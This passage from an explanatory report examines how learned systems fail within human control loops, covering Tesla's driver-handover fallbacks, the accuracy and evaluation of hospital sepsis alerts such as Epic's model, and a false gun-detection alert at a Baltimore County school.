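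Tesla's reply to the letter was due on 12 August. The case was still an engineering analysis in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

### Why the fallback needs its own hazard analysis

Tesla's monitor relies on the driver to take over, which takes time. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and the driver needs 2.5 s to notice an alert, look up and brake, the car covers 69 m in that time and another 55 m while braking at 7 m/s². The alert therefore has to come about 125 m before a stationary obstacle. If fog limits visibility to 80 m, an alert at the instant the obstacle appears is too late unless the car has already slowed to about 73 km/h or less. A hazard analysis of the handover would therefore lead to a requirement that the car slow down as visibility falls, even when no obstacle is in view.

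The calculation also assumes a driver who is awake and watching. Tesla checks this mainly with a cabin camera, which is another monitor. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, the check does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. People put on sunglasses in low sun, so glare could defeat the checks on the road cameras and the driver at the same time.

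On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part.

Other fallbacks depend on their context too:

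| Fallback | Where it helps | Where it creates a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | A slow, quiet street | A motorway or a railway crossing |
| Pull over | A breakdown in traffic | A person is trapped under the car, as in San Francisco |
| Hand over to the driver | An attentive driver with several seconds to react | A sleeping driver, or an obstacle close ahead |
| Slow down gradually | Fog on an empty road | A pedestrian has already stepped out |
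| Ignore the unfamiliar object | A bank of cloud that looks like a lorry | A real person, such as SMIRK's construction worker |

Analysts can treat each fallback as a control action and examine it with STPA. Like a brake command, a fallback can end too soon. On a road with patches of fog, a monitor might switch between alarm and all-clear every few seconds, and a car that resumed its speed at each all-clear would enter the next patch too fast. The car could instead stay slow until the images have been clear for, say, half a minute, but this would increase the availability loss.

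Some errors need a milder response. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that when a classifier is uncertain between "car" and "truck", the system could use the broader category "vehicle" and continue operating. This works when both labels require the same behaviour, which is often not the case for "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

To choose a fallback by context, the car has to determine what kind of road it is on and whether anything is close behind, since both affect whether stopping is safe. It may get that information from the cameras that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. Speed sensors, radar and a stored map do not depend on the cameras, but the analysis has to cover their errors too. Cruise's map, for example, had the edge of the lane wrong.

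## Loops that run through people: clinical alerts and security alarms

In hospitals and security systems, a person is part of the loop from the start, whereas a car usually hands control to a person only when its software cannot handle a situation. A model labels a patient as likely to develop sepsis, or an object as a gun, and a nurse, doctor or guard decides what to do. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the best-studied example. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives.

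In a clinical alert loop, the model scores each patient, and the software sends an alert if the score passes a threshold. Someone has to notice the alert, judge whether it is right and act on it. The outcome then enters the patient's record, which developers use to evaluate and retrain the model.

A weakness at any link limits the benefit of the whole loop. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will develop sepsis. Staff notice 70% of those alerts, believe 60% of the ones they notice, and act in time on 90% of the ones they believe. About 30% of the patients then benefit (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). Raising the model's sensitivity to 90% would increase this to 34%, but getting staff to notice 90% of the alerts would increase it to 39%.

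### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients will develop sepsis, and the model detects 80% of those patients (its sensitivity) and gives no alert for 90% of the others (its specificity).

| | Will develop sepsis | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |

Of the 1,140 alerts, 160 (14%) are true. The model raises false alarms for a tenth of the patients without sepsis, but these patients outnumber those with sepsis 49 to 1. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of true alerts to only 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 25%.

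The share of alerts that are true also depends on what the evaluator counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026) studied a model that ran in three Boston-area hospitals without showing staff its scores. When they counted each hospital stay once, 14.5% of the alerts were true, but the share fell to about 4% when they checked each hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours.

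The count per stay understates the model's false alarms. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. The hourly count may exaggerate the burden on staff, because a patient whose score stays high counts as a new false alarm every hour, and a hospital doesn't have to repeat the alert each time.

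Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for a few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the model became barely better than chance at telling which patients were about to develop sepsis. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Muting therefore needs its own hazard analysis, like the fallbacks in the previous section.

### The Epic Sepsis Model since 2018

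Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

The usual summary score for such models is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Epic's model scored 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A later review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, reports that the study also found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and that 12% of alerts were true. These figures imply that the model would have raised an alert in about 18% of stays and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

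Epic had reported much better performance. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. He said the analysis was not wrong, but he considered that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

When the prediction is made matters as much as the definition. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a study in which the model's reported accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to detect the clinicians' suspicion. The STPA of the neonatal alarm had identified this problem as an unsafe choice of training data.

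Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table gives the range of results across the four systems, with the alert threshold in each system set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

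| | Original | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 was better in every system, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

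Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the sensitivity there falls to 42%.

### Whether patients did better

Predicting sepsis earlier helps only if treatment changes. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) found nine studies in which clinicians received a model's output while they could still act on it. Four of those studies were on sepsis.

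| Alert and setting | Design | Patients with sepsis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's original model plus a message to a pharmacist, one US emergency department | Randomised by patient | 598 | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 h instead of 3.0 h; median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5 |
| Learned alert on a shared screen, one Thai emergency department | Randomised by shift | 574 | 68% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% under a rule-based alert |
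| TREWS, five US hospitals | Cohort | 6,877 | Mortality 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours |
| COMPOSER, two US emergency departments | Before and after | 6,217 | Mortality 9.5%, compared with an expected 11.4% |

The Epic result is surprising after the 2021 validation. Part of the explanation may be that the original model worked much better in some hospitals than in others. The pharmacist may also have mattered more than the model, since prompting someone who can get antibiotics to the patient shortens the loop. The trial tested the model and the pharmacist together, so their effects cannot be separated.

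The mortality figures come from weaker designs. The TREWS study compared patients by whether clinicians confirmed their alerts quickly. Quick confirmation may reflect a clearer diagnosis or a better-staffed shift, either of which could improve survival even without the alert. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias.

COMPOSER's reported benefit depends heavily on a statistical forecast. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports mortality of 10.3% before the alert was introduced and 9.5% afterwards. A rough calculation shows that chance alone could explain this difference. The reported benefit of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives in five months, comes from comparing the 9.5% with a forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. The improvement was statistically significant at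 only one of the two hospitals.

None of the four studies is a randomised trial designed to measure deaths from sepsis. The review includes one randomised trial with mortality as its main outcome. In that trial, a model analysed the electrocardiograms of 15,965 patients in Taiwan and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. After 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. A learned alert can probably save lives, but the evidence for sepsis alerts is less certain.

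### When treatment removes the outcome

Suppose staff respond to the 1,140 alerts in the earlier example, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 160 flagged patients who would have developed it. The records then show sepsis in only 80 flagged patients. The share of true alerts appears to have fallen from 14% to 7%, and sensitivity from 80% to 67% (80 of 120 cases), although the model has not changed.

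Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and the measured share of true alerts about 65% too low. They propose a correction:

true share = observed share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate) / (alert rate)

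In the example, the model lowers the sepsis rate from 2% to 1.2%, an effect of −0.008, and the alert rate is 0.114. The corrected share is 0.07 + 0.008/0.114, or 14%, as before. The effect is hard to estimate because that requires knowing how well the treatment works and accounting for everything that influences who receives it. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, while Epic's produces a new score every 15 minutes.

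Sepsis records can also err in the other direction, making alerts look more accurate than they are. Researchers usually count a case only if the patient has failing organs and staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders. If 49 of the 980 false alarms lead to cultures and antibiotics for patients whose organs are failing for another reason, researchers will count those patients as having sepsis. If the alerts prevented no sepsis, the share of true alerts would then appear to be 18%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their 2026 results for version 2, but sepsis rates did not change after hospitals introduced it, which suggests that the effect was small.

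Retraining a model on the records of patients who were treated early because of its alerts can make it worse. If early treatment has lowered the flagged patients' recorded risk from 14% to 7%, the new model learns that similar patients are at fairly low risk. With an alert threshold of 10%, it would stop flagging them, and they would miss out on early treatment.

Good scores after deployment can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can harm patients through the treatment decisions it influences and still distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients well. For example, if doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients with a low predicted chance of survival, more of those patients die, and the predictions appear correct.

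A model can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. Jatho and colleagues analysed drug-misuse scores and found that they are optimised to reduce the illegal supply of prescription drugs, although the programmes aim to prevent overdoses. They conclude that the scores could increase deaths. A pharmacist who refuses a patient because of a high score might reduce that supply but drive the patient to a more dangerous drug.

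Evaluators can avoid the feedback by running a model silently, as Tuttle and colleagues did, or by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients. Both methods become ethically difficult once staff rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues could not silence both versions in their 2026 study because the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

### Rules on updating a deployed model

Since 2022, US law has let the manufacturer of a medical device include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan for a learned model describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act similarly provides for changes specified in advance, although its duties for medical devices do not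 apply yet. US device rules exempt some software that only supports a clinician's decision.

Such a plan depends on the quality of the measurements that trigger an update. If a plan called for retraining whenever sensitivity fell below 75%, the sepsis alert in the example, at 67%, would be retrained even though it was successful. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review from January 2026, reports that the FDA and European authorities stress continued monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance. Many health systems also lack the staff and equipment to monitor performance.

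Only about 9% of FDA-authorised AI models in healthcare had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a study cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. Mirugwe cites another study that found manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by November 2024, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Problems that appear so soon may have been present from the start, so testing before deployment matters as much as controlling updates.

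### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which searches the school's camera images, flagged the crisp packet he was holding as a weapon. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him, searched him and found no weapon.

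People had checked the alert before the police arrived. Omnilert said its reviewers had confirmed the detection and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's security department then reviewed the alert and cancelled it because there was no weapon. The principal had also received the alert and did not realise the department had cancelled it. She reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

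Omnilert expressed regret and acknowledged that the object was not a gun, but said the process had worked as intended because it had led people to check the alert quickly. The district's superintendent also said the system had done its job by raising an alert for people to check.

These statements describe the software fairly, but not the whole loop. The district's reviewers reached the right answer, but armed officers still confronted a student. In STPA's terms, the principal's call was an unsafe control action caused by an outdated process model, because she believed the alert was still active. A more accurate classifier would have prevented this incident, but the same communication failure could follow the next false alarm.

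A school using a gun detector has to expect a higher proportion of false alarms than a hospital using a sepsis alert, because guns are far rarer in schools than sepsis is in hospitals. Suppose a district's cameras record ten million hand-held objects a year, two of which are guns. A classifier that detects both guns and mistakes one in 100,000 of the other objects for a gun raises about 100 false alarms, so 98% of its alerts are false.

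The district could withhold alerts from principals until its reviewers have finished, but this would delay the response to a real gun. It could instead send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and require the school's officer to check the alert's status before calling for support. That check might take only a few seconds.

### When human review works

A good reviewer can filter out most false alerts. If nurses reject 95% of the 980 false alerts in the sepsis example and mistakenly reject 5% of the 160 true ones, 49 false and 152 true alerts remain. The share of true alerts rises from 14% to 76%, but the nurses miss eight patients. A nurse who has stopped reading the alerts misses all 160, and one who approves every alert removes no false alerts.

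Constant false alarms encourage staff to stop reading alerts. A TREWS researcher said in the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that most earlier systems had been wrong much more often than right, which undermined confidence. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as fatigue.

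COMPOSER produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and nurses closed only about 6% of them without responding. To limit false alarms, the model withholds a prediction when a patient's data look unfamiliar, much like the monitors in the previous section. The difference is consistent with alert fatigue, but the two systems also differ in their users and how they deliver alerts. The nurses had also used COMPOSER for only five months, so their attention might have declined later.

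Over-reliance is the opposite problem, and the sepsis studies provide little evidence about it. Nurses using COMPOSER chose "will notify MD immediately" for about 55% of alerts. Taj and colleagues put the share of COMPOSER's alerts that were true at 20%. If that held in daily use, at least 63% of those notifications concerned patients without sepsis. This may have been reasonable, since a doctor would check the patient next. Over-reliance would do harm if patients without sepsis received antibiotics they did not need, but Boussina and colleagues did not measure how many did.

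Reviewers need enough time. In the four health systems that used version 2 of Epic's model, a correct alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which is long enough to examine a patient. By contrast, the remote agent who misjudged a school bus's signals for Waymo had to answer while the car was in traffic.

People who review alarms also need information, particularly evidence that the model did not use. A nurse can take the patient's temperature again. Omnilert's reviewers apparently had only the camera images, which may explain why they confirmed the software's mistake. Rismani and colleagues add that a doctor who does not understand the reason for an alarm may order the wrong test. Designers can show which measurements raised the score and how certain that score is, much as the mammography robot has to show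 when its posture estimate is provisional.

Finally, a reviewer's decision has to change what happens next. The security department in Baltimore County could cancel the alert but did not stop the call to the police. Taj and colleagues include a study of 19 US hospitals in which remote nurses reviewed hourly risk scores and could escalate to a rapid response team on site. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower than in hospitals that had not yet introduced the programme. The hospitals were not randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

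Taj and colleagues conclude that an alert's benefit appears to depend as much on who receives it and what they do as on the model's accuracy. This is plausible, but none of their nine studies compared two ways of delivering the same alert. A hospital could test this by sending identical alerts to nurses on some wards and pharmacists on others, then comparing deaths and unnecessary antibiotics.
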